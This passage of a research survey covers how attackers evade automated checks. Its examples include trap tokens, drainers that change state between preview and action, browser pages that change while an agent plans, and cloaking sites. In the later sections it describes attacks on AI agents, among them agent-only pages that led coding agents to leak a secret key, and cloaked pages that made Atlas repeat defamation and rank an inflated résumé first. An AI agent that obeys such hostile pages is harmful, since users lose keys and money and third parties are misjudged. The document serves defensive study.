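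Gan, Wang and Lin (2023) had already warned in *Why Trick Me* that a simple simulated sale misses traps whose creators switch them on later. Their method tracks who has bought a token and simulates sales from those buyers' accounts as new blocks arrive, so it needs at least one victim before it can detect some kinds of trap. It flagged 8,443 of 10,000 randomly chosen pools on Uniswap, a large exchange.

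That 84% is not a reliable estimate of the fraud rate on Uniswap. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can also flag legitimate tokens such as USDC, whose issuer can block accounts, and they do not report an error rate. The least common kind of trap in their sample shortchanges the buyer at the moment of purchase. They suspect it is rare because simulations catch it easily, but they did not test this. If they are right, fraudsters are already adapting to simulation.

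### Traps for trading bots

Some trap tokens target programs. In an early example from 2021, a trader named Nathan Worsley released two tokens, Salmonella and Listeria, to catch sandwich bots, which profit by trading just before and after other people's transactions. CoinDesk (2021) reported that Worsley gained 130 ETH, worth about $250,000, much of it from a bot operated by the mining pool Ethermine.

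Gan and colleagues explain that Salmonella behaved normally for its owner, but when anyone else traded it, the recipient got only 10% of the tokens while the contract logged a transfer of the full amount. The contract did not need to detect a simulation, because it logged the same false amount in simulated and real trades. A simulator that relied on the log would have reported a full purchase.

Checking the account's balance would have revealed the shortfall in this case, but the token's contract also supplies the balance, and Gan and colleagues warn that a hostile developer can falsify it too. They therefore look for contradictions between the log and the balance. A simulated sale gives stronger evidence because the proceeds are in a currency the trap's creator does not control.

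In *Insecurity Through Obscurity*, Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2025) found 104 real attacks on trading bots between 2021 and 2025, with total losses of about $2.76 million. Only three had been publicly reported before. In 101 of them, the attacker used a malicious token. Each of these bots was a contract that held money and accepted commands in any transaction its owner had started. The attacker created what looked like a profitable trade, the owner's software sent the bot to take it, and the token's code then used that same transaction to make the bot hand over its funds.

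Many of these tokens attacked only when the transaction came from a targeted account, so anyone who simulated a trade from another account would have seen an ordinary token. This resembles cloaking. The sensible response is to simulate from the account that will make the real trade, which HoneyCheck allows. Yang and colleagues do not say whether the victims had simulated their trades, so we can't tell from their data how often a simulation failed to reveal an attack.

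They also describe how the attacks changed. Bot operators who noticed the pattern could refuse tokens that broke the ERC-20 standard. In a later attack, the tokens were genuine, so checking them alone would have found nothing wrong. The hostile contract was at the address to which the bot had to send a refund as part of the deal.

These traps falsify their logs, wait out a quick test or select their victims. None has been shown to read a placeholder value and change its behaviour, as Zengo's contract did. The 26 contracts from WalletProbe are the only published candidates for a true red pill outside the laboratory, and their purpose is unproven.

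### Agents that hold wallets

An AI agent with a wallet may rely on its software framework, the service that holds its key or an outside company to simulate its transactions. ChainClaw, for example, builds the simulation into the agent's framework. Alqithami describes agents that use a separate signing service to sign transactions without asking a person each time. The agent proposes a transaction, an evaluator compares it with a set of rules, and the service releases a signature only after verifying the evaluator's decision. A simulation can serve as one of the guards by listing the transaction's approvals, outside calls and net changes in assets before the service signs it.

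These arrangements stop a misled agent from approving its own proposal, but they don't make the simulation more accurate. If the simulator fills in a value that real blocks never contain, the evaluator receives the same false result that a person would have seen in Zengo's demonstration. Agents that use the same simulation company share its weaknesses.

Another approach uses a language model to judge the simulated result. *DeepTx* (2025) runs the transaction either on a local copy of the chain or through a commercial service, then extracts a description of its effects for the model to assess. It also considers evidence the contract can't control, including the sender's recent transaction pattern and, when available, the address of the web page that requested the signature. That evidence could expose a fraud even if the contract behaved differently in simulation. The model might also flag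 a return of $30 on ten cents as implausible, the kind of common-sense check that Zengo recommends to human users.

In Ghosh's laboratory tests, a fixed list of permitted transactions prevented 71.4% of the attacks, compared with 57.9% for simulation alone. Most of the attacks that defeated simulation relied on changes made after the check, so the results are limited evidence about contracts that recognise a simulator. A list of approved contracts would be immune to simulator detection because it doesn't rely on the preview, but it would also stop the agent from using new contracts.

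As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an AI agent losing money to a contract that recognised a simulation. The nearest recent theft involved an ordinary trading bot, which had reportedly carried out about 70% of the sandwich attacks on Ethereum in the year to October 2025. Torpey (2026), in *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M*, reports that an attacker spent weeks setting up 66 counterfeit tokens and fake pools that looked profitable to the bot.

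To make these trades, the bot gave the attacker's contracts permission to spend its tokens. The early trades used up each permission immediately and did no harm. Later trades left some of the permission unused, and once enough had built up, the attacker took genuine tokens worth about $7.5 million. Torpey does not say whether the bot simulated its trades, and nothing in the account suggests that the contracts could detect a simulation. An accurate simulation of the later trades would have shown a leftover permission but no theft, because the attacker took the tokens afterwards, in separate transactions.

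## Changes made between the check and the action

Contracts and programs that recognise a rehearsal depend on some difference between the trial and the live run, but an attacker who can change the environment after the trial doesn't need one. Even if the agent's check gives a correct result, the action can still do harm because it takes effect in a situation the agent never checked.

This problem is much older than AI agents. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a classic case from Unix-style file systems. A program with special privileges checks that a file is safe to open and then opens it, using the same file name both times. Between the two steps, an attacker who can edit the directory can make that name point to another file. The program then opens the second file with its special privileges, even though it checked only the first one.

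Operating system designers responded in two ways. A program can open the file once and use that same reference for both the check and the action, so later changes to what the file name points to have no effect. Or the system can offer a single operation that checks and opens the file with no gap in between. Programs that can do neither at least keep the two steps close together. This is harder for agents, because a language model usually takes several seconds to choose an action after an observation.

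### Contracts that change after the preview

In the "Claim" theft of 143.45 ETH, the thieves changed the contract's stored data after the wallet had previewed the transaction. According to Scam Sniffer, the victim signed about 30 seconds after the change.

Ethereum adds a block roughly every 12 seconds, so the dangerous version of the contract had probably been on the public ledger for two blocks when the victim signed. A second preview at that moment would have shown the wallet emptying.

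A change made after signing is harder to catch. In February 2024 the security company Blowfish reported two "drainers", scripts that empty victims' wallets, on the Solana blockchain. Crypto News Australia's *Scam-as-a-Service on Solana Identified* explains that the scripts, Aqua and Vanish, were sold in marketplaces for ready-made scam tools. The victim signs a transaction that either pays money into the wallet or takes money out, depending on a condition in the transaction. The preview shows an incoming payment, but the attackers reverse the condition after the victim signs.

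Applications on Solana can get permission to submit a user's signed transaction themselves, so an attacker who runs one controls the delay between the signature and the result. A second preview immediately before signing would show the same harmless payment as the first.

crypto.news' *Blowfish exposes new ‘aqua, vanish’ bit-flip drainers on Solana* describes this "bit-flip" trick as altering encrypted data without the key, which is a different attack with the same name. Here the attackers change an ordinary value on the chain. Blowfish said it had added automatic defences against both scripts. Neither news report gives a figure for the thefts, so they are evidence that criminal tools were on sale but not of how much damage the tools did.

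An attacker doesn't need a delay of several seconds, because each block contains many transactions that run one after another. Hu and colleagues consider a user's transaction whose result depends on a value in a contract, and a second transaction that changes this value earlier in the same block. The wallet previews the user's transaction by itself, against the state before either has run. It can't account for the other transaction, which may not exist yet.

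All ten simulators that Hu and colleagues tested had this weakness, which they call an "inherent limitation" of simulators. Vendors can't repair it as they can the programming mistake of using placeholder values that let a contract recognise MetaMask and Rabby. Hu and colleagues don't estimate how much money the weakness has cost, but they expect the usual loss to come from manipulated prices, where the user pays more for a token or receives less than the preview showed.

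They advise warning users about contracts prone to this kind of interference, using either a list or a tool that tests for it. That makes sense for well-known exchanges, but a list offers little protection against a contract that a thief has just created, and a warning doesn't tell the user what the transaction will do.

### Approvals signed early and used later

The largest recent theft to exploit a delay of this kind involved no contract that recognised a simulation. On 1 April 2026, attackers took about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform on Solana. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) concludes that the cause was neither a flaw in a smart contract nor a stolen key. The attackers obtained genuine approvals and used them later. (Other figures for the loss range from $280 million, in Garcia (2026), in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million*, to $295 million.)

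Drift's most powerful operations required approval from any two of the five members of its Security Council. A signed Solana transaction normally includes a reference to a recent block and expires after about 90 seconds, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*. Solana's *Durable nonces* describes an alternative, the durable nonce, which replaces that reference with a stored value and so removes the time limit. This helps people who keep their keys on an offline computer, because they can sign a transaction now and submit it later.

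BlockSec reconstructed the preparations from public records. By 23 March, two council members had apparently signed long-lived transactions of this type, probably after phishing or misleading requests. Drift changed the council's membership on 27 March, which made those signatures useless. By 30 March, the attackers seem to have had two valid signatures again.

On 1 April the attackers waited until Drift had made a routine test withdrawal, and about a minute later submitted two transactions that gave them control of the platform. They set a false price for their own nearly worthless token, deposited it as collateral, and made 31 withdrawals of real assets in about 12 minutes.

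Unlike in the "Claim" theft, the transactions here were already harmful when the council members signed them, so their own check had failed before any time passed. The unlimited approvals made that mistake much more damaging. With ordinary transactions, the attackers would have needed to collect two signatures and use them within about 90 seconds. That might have been possible, but they could not have held the approvals until a convenient day.

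A longer timelock, a compulsory wait between approval and execution, could also have helped Drift. Many organisations put one on powerful operations, but Drift had set its timelock to zero. A timelock widens the gap between the check and the action, but the pending operation is public and defenders have time to cancel it. The waiting approvals at Drift were dangerous because only the attackers knew about them and could decide when to execute them.

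Solana's developers are considering removing durable nonces. According to *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026), the removal would take effect no earlier than 5 May 2027, and only once a replacement is available, because exchanges and companies that store customers' assets rely on the feature.

### Web pages that change while an agent is planning

An agent that uses a web browser looks at a page, sends what it sees to a language model, waits for a decision and then clicks. The page can change while the agent waits. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the page. An agent that planned to click on an article can click on the advertisement instead.

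The attacker in their study controls a website but not the agent, and doesn't hide instructions in the page's text. The page only has to change at the right moment, in a way that ordinary pages also change. Their definition compares the page at two times. Let a be the agent's action, s_c the state of the page when the agent looks at it, and s_u the state when the action takes effect. Bind(a, s) is the button, link or value that the action refers to when the page is in state s. The agent is vulnerable if

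s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

In words, the page has changed, and the same click now refers to something else.

One test page sells a plane ticket, and the user tells the agent to buy it if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500, so the agent decides to click the purchase button. While the model is working, the price rises to $700. The button hasn't moved, so the agent's click buys the ticket at the new price. The user pays $200 more than the agent saw and $100 more than the limit. The next page doesn't display the new price, so the agent gets no second chance to notice the change.

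The definition doesn't mention the user's limit, so a price rise from $500 to $550 would also change what the click refers to, even though the user would still be content with the purchase. A defence built on the definition will therefore stop some actions the user would have accepted.

Jiang and colleagues built nine such pages as the core of a benchmark called DynWeb and added five real websites: eBay and Amazon, with rotating promotions; Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, with live prices; and Google Sheets, with a shared spreadsheet. They tested ten open-source agents. An agent that failed one case of a given type of change failed every case of that type.

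| What changes | Built cases | Real cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, such as a pop-up that covers a button | 3 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Data, such as a price or the number in stock | 4 | 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity, such as a login code that expires | 2 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that withstood layout changes, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, choose a button by its identity in the page's code. If the button moves, the click follows it, and if the button disappears, the click usually fails. The other seven click at a position on the screen and hit whatever is there. One of them, Midscene, also reads the page's code, but it clicks by position and failed like the rest. The remedy is the same as for file systems, since an agent that holds a fixed reference to a button can't end up with a different one. This doesn't help with the ticket, where the button is the right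 one but its meaning has changed.

The perfect failure rates come from laboratory demonstrations. They show that agents don't look again before acting. Because the researchers set when the built pages changed, the results can't show how often a page changes at the wrong moment in normal use. The real websites had no attacker, and some of the failures there were trivial, such as an agent reporting a share price a few seconds late. Jiang and colleagues also recorded only whether the mismatch occurred, since the damage depends on what an attacker does next.

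### Checking the page again before the click

Jiang and colleagues add a monitor to the browser to close most of the gap. The monitor starts when the agent looks at the page, and it records changes to the text, buttons and layout while the model plans. Just before the agent acts, the software checks this record. If the record is empty, the click goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels the action and notifies the user that the page has changed.

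The researchers tried the monitor on one agent, a sample application from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases. They ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. The agent failed every case without the monitor and none with it. Warning the model in its instructions that pages might change made no difference. The model still bases its decision on what it saw earlier.

The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, which is negligible when the model takes 5 to 15 seconds to plan. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the final inspection and the click because they are separate commands. If planning takes 10 seconds, the monitor makes the exposed period about 77 times shorter.

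The position of the remaining gap matters as well. Before, an attacker could change the page at any time during the planning. Now the change has to come after the inspection, and the attacker can't see when that happens. Jiang and colleagues estimate the risk with a simple model. If planning is equally likely to take any time between a and b seconds, and the remaining gap lasts w seconds, then a single change to the page succeeds with a probability of at most

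w / (b − a)

The researchers found that their agent took between 10 and 15 seconds to plan, which gives a predicted maximum success rate of 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In a stress test, changes at a fixed time succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials and changes at random times in 3 of 1,000, about a tenth of that maximum. The researchers point out that real planning times do not fall neatly between two bounds and that the remaining gap varies. These rates are low for one purchase, but a site that receives many thousands of agents could still expect some changes to succeed.

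False alarms are likely to be a bigger everyday problem. Many sites constantly refresh their ads, and the researchers acknowledge that such harmless changes can interrupt the agent. They measured how often the monitor prevented a mistake, but not how often the agent then finished its task. In the login code example, cancelling the action stops the agent from submitting an expired code, but the user is still not logged in.

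The monitor also checks only the page. A dishonest shop could keep displaying $500 but charge $700, and the monitor would record no change.

### Files and tool results

Agents that work through tools have the same problem between one call and the next. An agent might find a free hour in a calendar, then try to book it after a colleague has taken it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, made the first study dedicated to this problem. They took 66 tasks from an existing benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging work, choosing tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later step relied on something the agent had read earlier that could have changed since.

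They tried three defences. The first rewrites the user's request to discourage plans to check something and act on it later. The second monitors the agent's tool calls and stops it when it reaches a pair of calls that a language model has labelled risky. The third merges a risky pair into one tool, which makes both calls without returning to the model in between. With all three in place, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If these are shares of all 66 tasks, the difference is about three tasks.

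The gain is small because the first two defences hardly worked. Rewriting reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong think the requests were already so explicit that the agent had little choice of tools. The detector found only 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's plans. It had access to the tool descriptions but not the user's request, and the same two tools can be safe in one task and risky in another.

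Where the researchers could merge the tools, the average time between the two calls fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds, about 95%. But the detector has to find the pairs first, so most stayed unmerged. Merging is also difficult when the model has to reason about the first result before making the second call.

The two headline percentages are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The researchers judged by hand that 55 of 66 plans (83%) were vulnerable, yet only 12% of the completed runs counted as vulnerable. They don't explain the difference, but the automatic detector may have done the counting, since a detector that finds 14% of 55 vulnerable plans would flag about eight, or 12% of 66. If so, the true rates before and after would both be much higher. Neither headline percentage is a rate of successful attacks, because the study looked for plans that an attacker could exploit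 and did not change anything while the agent was working.

Rashidi describes a related flaw in older versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project before working on it, but in some circumstances the older versions could run the project's code before the user had answered. This differs from the other cases, in which something changed between the check and the action. Anthropic has fixed the flaw, and the public record that Rashidi cites documents the weakness, not an attack.

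### A fresher preview or a shorter gap

After the "Claim" theft, Scam Sniffer advised wallets to repeat the simulation about as often as the chain adds blocks, and again before any important operation. It also advised them to show how old a preview is and warn the user when it has expired. An earlier system, *TxT* (2023), ran a proposed transaction against the current state of Ethereum and similarly required the user to verify that no other transaction had changed the contracts in the meantime.

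These measures can reveal changes made before the user signs, so they would have exposed the "Claim" theft, but they can't reveal changes made afterwards. A user who refreshed the preview just before signing would still have lost money to the Solana drainers, and so would a user whose transaction came second in a block. Ghosh's simulation guard had the same weakness.

How much a shorter gap helps depends on who is making the changes. Suppose that relevant changes happen by chance, once a minute on average. The probability of at least one change within a gap of g seconds is then

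1 − e^(−g/60)

The probability of a change between the check and the action is about 15% for a 10-second gap and 0.2% for a 0.13-second gap. But the calculation assumes that changes are unrelated to the agent. Someone who can see the action coming and choose when to interfere may succeed however short the gap is.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured both situations. They scripted 16 kinds of operation an agent might carry out on a company's computer systems, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, and ran them on a real database. One safeguard they tested reads the current state just before the action, decides whether the action is still safe, then carries it out as a separate step.

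When other programs made changes at random times, this safeguard let through unsafe actions in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with up to 66% with no safeguard. The researchers then forced a change into the short gap between the last check and the action. In this test, 45.5% of the actions were unsafe, the same as with no check. That equals the share of conditions that involved a harmful change (five of 11), so the last-moment check stopped none of them.

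The browser monitor falls between these two cases, since the attacker wants to make the change during the gap but has to guess when the gap will occur. Attacks on a blockchain are closer to the second case. Attackers can watch pending transactions and try to get their own in first, so signing quickly gives the user little protection.

The remaining option, which is the other remedy from file systems, is to remove the gap. Databases can do this by checking a condition and making a change in one indivisible step. Zheng and colleagues compared two conditions for such a step. The stricter one cancels the action if the record has changed in any way since the agent read it. The other cancels it only if the facts that made the action safe no longer hold. For example, an agent may want to publish a data set that has passed its tests. If someone adds a note to the record, the first condition cancels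 the publication, while the second allows it as long as the data still pass.

Both conditions prevented every unsafe action in the main test. The stricter condition also blocked 80% of the actions where the change was harmless, and the agent safely completed 38.1% of its attempts. The condition on the facts blocked none of those harmless cases, and the agent safely completed 74.4% of its attempts. Some attempts could not succeed under any rule. The browser monitor resembles the stricter condition, which is a reason to expect many unnecessary interruptions on busy pages.

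A condition on the facts works only if it lists the right facts. Zheng and colleagues prepared five further dangers that their conditions did not cover, and the conditions stopped none of them. In one, another program began to use a file just as the agent was about to delete it. The condition did not check the table that recorded who was using the file. Adding that table to the condition helped when the new use was already on record, but not when the two operations overlapped. The deletion was safe in both situations only after the researchers made the two programs take turns.

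Web browsers don't let agents check a condition and act on it in one indivisible step. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept a click together with a condition and perform the click only if the condition still holds. Some blockchains already let a transaction include a requirement on its own result, known as a post-condition.

The software around the model also has to keep track of what the agent read, because models do this unreliably. When Zheng and colleagues let the model supply the version number of the record it had read, some models gave the wrong number. Sometimes the wrong number matched the changed record, and 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe action. When the software kept the number, no decisions did.

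Models also respond differently to a refused action depending on what information they receive about it. In cases where no retry could be safe, agents that learned only that the record had changed, and could then see only a possibly outdated copy of it, retried 48.2% of the time. Agents that learned which condition had failed and what the current value was retried 1.6% of the time. The test used small models that run on local machines, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current systems.

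## Websites that show different visitors different pages

In cloaking, a server deceives some visitors by sending them a different page. Two visitors can open the same address in the same second and receive different pages. Software in an agent's browser can notice when a shop raises a price while the agent is planning, but it can't detect cloaking this way, because neither page changes after it is received.

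Each request to a web server comes from a network address and carries a user agent, a short text that identifies the visitor's software. The server compares such details with stored information about visitors to choose which page to send. Most sites that do this have legitimate reasons, such as sending phones a simpler layout or showing local prices. A cloaking site uses the same method to hide a harmful page from inspectors.

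### Search results and advertisements

A search engine ranks pages by what its crawler, a program that reads web pages, finds on them. A seller of counterfeit handbags therefore benefits from showing the crawler a respectable page and sending shoppers to the shop. Wang, Savage and Voelker tracked the practice for more than five months by collecting search results and checking whether crawlers and browsers received different pages.

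The best-known study, *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), came from Google and North Carolina State University. Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues obtained the ten cloaking programs discussed most on underground forums, priced from $167 to $13,188. Several of the programs used the same list of 54,166 crawler addresses, sold by subscription for $350 a year and updated twice a day. Another list covered more than 51 million addresses, including those of 30 security companies and several universities.

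To detect cloaking, the researchers requested each page with 11 different browser profiles. Some identified themselves as Google's crawler, while others imitated ordinary people on home or mobile connections. A classifier then compared the text, structure, appearance and topics of the returned pages. Comparing topics helps separate cloaking from honest variation, because a phone version of a page looks different but covers the same topic.

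The labelled pages included about 75,000 from legitimate sites and 20,000 from known cloaked shops. Invernizzi and colleagues reported in their conference slides that the classifier caught 82% of the cloaked pages and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the legitimate ones. The paper's headline figure is 95.5% accuracy, but a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 79% on the same pages, because most of them were legitimate.

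Applied to 135,577 new addresses, the classifier flagged 11.7% of search results for luxury goods and 4.9% of advertisements for health products and software. If p is the true share of cloaked pages and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier should flag a share of

0.82p + 0.009(1 − p)

Solving for p gives 13.3% for the search results and 4.9% for the advertisements. The second figure changes little because missed pages and false alarms nearly cancel, but about one in six flagged advertisements would be a false alarm. The error rates may have changed, since the legitimate pages in the labelled set came from popular sites and the new ones came from searches that attract fraud.

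That choice of searches also means neither figure applies to the web as a whole. Earlier studies cited by Invernizzi and colleagues found cloaking in 2.2% of results for trending searches and in 61% of results for one search for a cheap prescription drug.

### The limits of comparing views

Comparing views has the same weakness as running malware in several sandboxes, since a server that recognises every view as an inspection sends the harmless page each time. Suppose a server recognises each view as an inspection 90% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, all 11 of 11 views would come back harmless 31% of the time (0.9¹¹). But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because if all 11 requests come from addresses on the site's blocklist, for example, the extra views add almost no chance of seeing the harmful page.

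The realism of an inspector's views of a page matters more than their number. Invernizzi and colleagues found that the simplest checks, on the visitor's address, declared name and previous page, accounted for only about a fifth of the cloaked search results and a quarter of the cloaked advertisements. An inspector who changed only the declared name would have missed most of the rest.

The researchers doubted that imitation users could keep up with cloaking software indefinitely, so they proposed checking the page in real users' browsers. The search engine would label each link with the topics its crawler had found, and the user's browser would check that the page it received had the same topics. This check is better because it examines the copy the user is about to rely on. A site could pass it only by showing the intended victim a page on the same topics. However, browsers might have to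 report what their users see, which raises privacy concerns.

### Phishing pages that turn scanners away

A phishing page imitates a bank or an employer to collect passwords. It stops being useful once security scanners find it and browsers start warning people away, so its operator has a strong reason to hide it from the scanners.

Estimates of how common cloaking is in phishing depend on what researchers count. *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) cites a study of 112,005 phishing sites, collected over 14 months in 2018 and 2019, in which the share using cloaking rose from 23.3% to 33.7%. That study looked only for cloaking code that runs in the visitor's browser, so it would have missed cloaking done on the server. Another team read the source code of 2,933 phishing kits, ready-made packages for setting up such sites, and found cloaking in 96.5% of them.

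A newer study of phishing kits found less cloaking. Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023 and found no evasion in 21.8% of them. Lists of blocked addresses appeared in 46.1% of the kits, and 24% blocked visitors by internet provider. One kit blocked anyone whose provider had "University" in its name. The two studies used different collections of kits and may have defined cloaking differently. Both also describe what the kits contain, which may differ from the features their users switched on.

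Much of this evasion is crude. Ousat and colleagues found almost identical blocklists in 126 kits, and they argue that this copying makes the kits easier to detect. They acknowledge that their collection may have missed more sophisticated kits.

Scanners have also been predictable. An earlier evaluation of 23 security crawlers, also cited in *PhishParrot*, found that they used too few network addresses and that their browsers looked too much alike. PhishParrot builds a browser profile for each suspicious link to try to pass as a potential victim. Phishing sites are especially likely to block known scanners, so an agent that asks a scanning service about a link depends on how well that service disguises itself.

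### Cloaking as a service for malicious packages

Criminals have also used cloaking with software packages. The Hacker News (2025) reported that between September and November 2025, someone using the name "dino_reborn" published seven malicious packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. The packages used Adspect, a commercial cloaking service. They were downloaded 1,830 times in total, though download counts don't reliably show how many people were harmed.

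The malicious npm packages collected 13 details about each visitor to a web page and sent them to Adspect, which judged whether the visitor was a researcher or a victim. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New npm Malware Campaign Redirects Victims to Crypto Sites*, researchers saw a harmless "white page", while victims saw a fake CAPTCHA with the name of a cryptocurrency service on it, which then redirected them to a malicious address.

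Safety's *NPM Malware Uses “Cloaking” Technology to Target StandX and Uniswap Users* analysed three of the packages and concluded that the cloaking was meant to hide the final payload from researchers and security tools. This documented crime targeted people who use cryptocurrency sites, and none of the three reports mentions AI agents among the victims. But a coding agent that tested such a package on a company's server might well have seen the white page and reported no problem.

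### Pages meant only for agents

In the cases so far, a machine inspects the page and a person is the victim. With AI agents, a site can instead show the harmless page to a person, or to a scanner it recognises, and the harmful page to the working agent. The usual advice to have a person look at the site then no longer helps, because that person sees nothing wrong.

Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, demonstrated this at the software company JFrog, using an internal documentation site for programmers. People who opened the site saw an ordinary page. When the server detected an agent, it sent a page that required authentication first and requested a secret key stored on the user's computer. The attack succeeded against Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, when it ran on each of Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

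The result is striking because the page wasn't made to look innocent and even explained how to retrieve the key. But it covers only one site, one agent program and three models from 2025. Zychlinski doesn't report how many times each model was tested or how often the server identified visitors correctly. The study also didn't compare the page with an uncloaked version, which might have obtained the key just as easily. The cloaking hid the request from human visitors, but the key leaked because the agent complied with the request.

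A month later, the AI security company SPLX published two tests with invented people. Its *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a website for a fictional designer, Zerphina Quortane. The server sent normal browsers a pleasant portfolio, but it sent visitors that identified themselves as AI services a page calling her a "Notorious Product Saboteur", with a history of failed projects and ethical violations. Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, and other AI tools repeated the accusations. SPLX reports that neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity detected a discrepancy.

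In the second test, Atlas scored five fictional job applicants from their web pages. The server sent AI visitors an inflated résumé for one of them, Natalie Carter, who came first with 88 points out of 100. When the same model received downloaded files of the résumés shown to human visitors, it gave her 26 points and put her last. The other four had the same scores both times, which suggests that the switch from web pages to files did not itself affect the scores.

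An inflated résumé would probably have raised her score even if everyone had seen it, but with the cloaking, a recruiter who opened her page to check would have found the modest version. Comparing topics, as in the search-engine proposal, might not reveal the trick either, because both versions describe the same person's career. SPLX, which sells protection against such attacks, reports one set of scores for each condition, with one job and one altered applicant. Atlas was only reading the pages in its "retrieval mode", so the test provides little evidence about agents that click and buy.

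In the Google DeepMind paper *AI Agent Traps* (2026), Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues include the idea in a wider catalogue of attacks on agents. In "dynamic cloaking", a site adds harmful content while the page is loading, but only after detecting an agent, so the content is missing from the page's original code. They write that there is evidence that malicious websites can do this, but the only evidence they cite is Zychlinski's paper. They also describe the agent's version as visually identical to the human one. Zychlinski discusses that variant, but the experiment used a visibly different page, which anyone watching the agent's screen could have noticed.

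According to The Decoder, Franklin has said that every type of trap in the paper has a documented proof of concept. Zychlinski's test provides one for dynamic cloaking. A proof of concept doesn't show that anyone has used the method against real users.

### Evidence from the open web

The largest relevant survey, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), looked for prompt injections rather than pages that vary by visitor. Prompt injections are text written so that a model will mistake it for instructions. The survey covered 1.2 billion web addresses, with most of the data coming from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In that archive, the researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Site owners wrote many of them to protect their content or expose bots. In tests with 13 models, at most 8% of attempts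 succeeded, and the rate was much lower when the models received the page with its structure intact.

About 70% of the injections in the full data set were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. This resembles cloaking, because people and agents read different text, but the server may be sending everyone the same file. If so, a reviewer can find the instruction by reading the page's code.

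The survey can't show how common agent-aware cloaking is. It mainly records what sites sent to one archive's crawler, and a site that reserves a page for shopping agents might send that crawler a harmless one. To measure the practice, researchers would have to request many of the same pages both as several real agents and as people, then compare the results. Zychlinski called for such a study in 2025. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study of this kind and no confirmed theft that used agent-aware cloaking.

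### How easily a site can recognise an agent

A site can single out agents only if it can recognise them, which is easy for some of the most widely used AI services. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked AI services about pages on servers that the researchers controlled and recorded the resulting visits. The programs that fetch pages for OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves by name. xAI's program presented itself as an ordinary browser and sent a median of six requests per question, from more than a thousand networks in all.

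Browsing agents, which click and type in a real browser, are harder to recognise by name. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) had six of these agents visit test sites, along with older kinds of bot and human visitors. They could tell all six agents from people and from one another by combining information about the network connection, the request and the browser. But the human visits came from only two laptops, so the study can't show how often ordinary visitors would be mistaken for agents.

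*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) used a broader human sample, with 56 students and seven browsing agents booking flights, shopping and writing forum posts on a test site. A classifier given only browser properties often confused three of the agents, which sometimes had identical browsers. Another classifier, given data on typing, scrolling and mouse movements, made almost no mistakes. A commercial detector from Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, identified one of the seven agents.

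Those near-perfect results come from favourable conditions. The classifier had trained on the same agents and tasks it was tested on, and the data held about 13 agent sessions for every human one. On most shopping sites people would far outnumber agents, so even a low error rate could lead the classifier to mistake many people for agents. Wang and colleagues also warn that future agents may behave more like people. A server also can't use behaviour to choose the first page it sends, because the visitor hasn't yet done anything on the site.

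Another study, *Known By Their Actions* (2026), gave every agent the same browser and the same possible actions, and still distinguished the underlying models by what the agents did. This matters because an attack that works on one model may fail on another.

All of these studies measured how well agents can be recognised, and none served the agents a harmful page. An attacker could manage with a less accurate classifier than an honest site needs, because a cloaking site that fails to recognise an agent sends it the harmless page and can still target later ones. A shop that blocks a customer by mistake loses a sale.

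### A first look and a committed visit

An agent may look at a site once to decide whether to use it and return later to log in or pay. A site that could tell the two visits apart could show an honest page on the first and a deceptive one on the second. There appears to be no public evidence that any site does this to AI agents. The tests by Zychlinski and SPLX compared people with agents, not two visits by the same agent.

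The ordinary web has precedents. *The Chameleon Attack* (2020) lists "repeat cloaking", in which content depends on a visitor's earlier visits, as one of four established types. Some of the programs that Invernizzi and colleagues bought could take account of the order of a visitor's actions. About one in ten of the cloaked search results and one in five of the cloaked advertisements waited for a click before showing their real content. A scanner that only loaded these pages found nothing wrong, so they came close to distinguishing visitors who were only looking from those who had committed to an action.

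Agents may also make the distinction easy unintentionally. If an assistant reads about a shop through its search tool and then buys through a browser, the two visits look quite different to the shop. Chen and colleagues found that none of the search tools they tested could read content that a page's scripts add after loading, which a browser normally displays. The search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also reused pages they had fetched for other users, so an answer could come from a copy that was 30 minutes to more than a day old.

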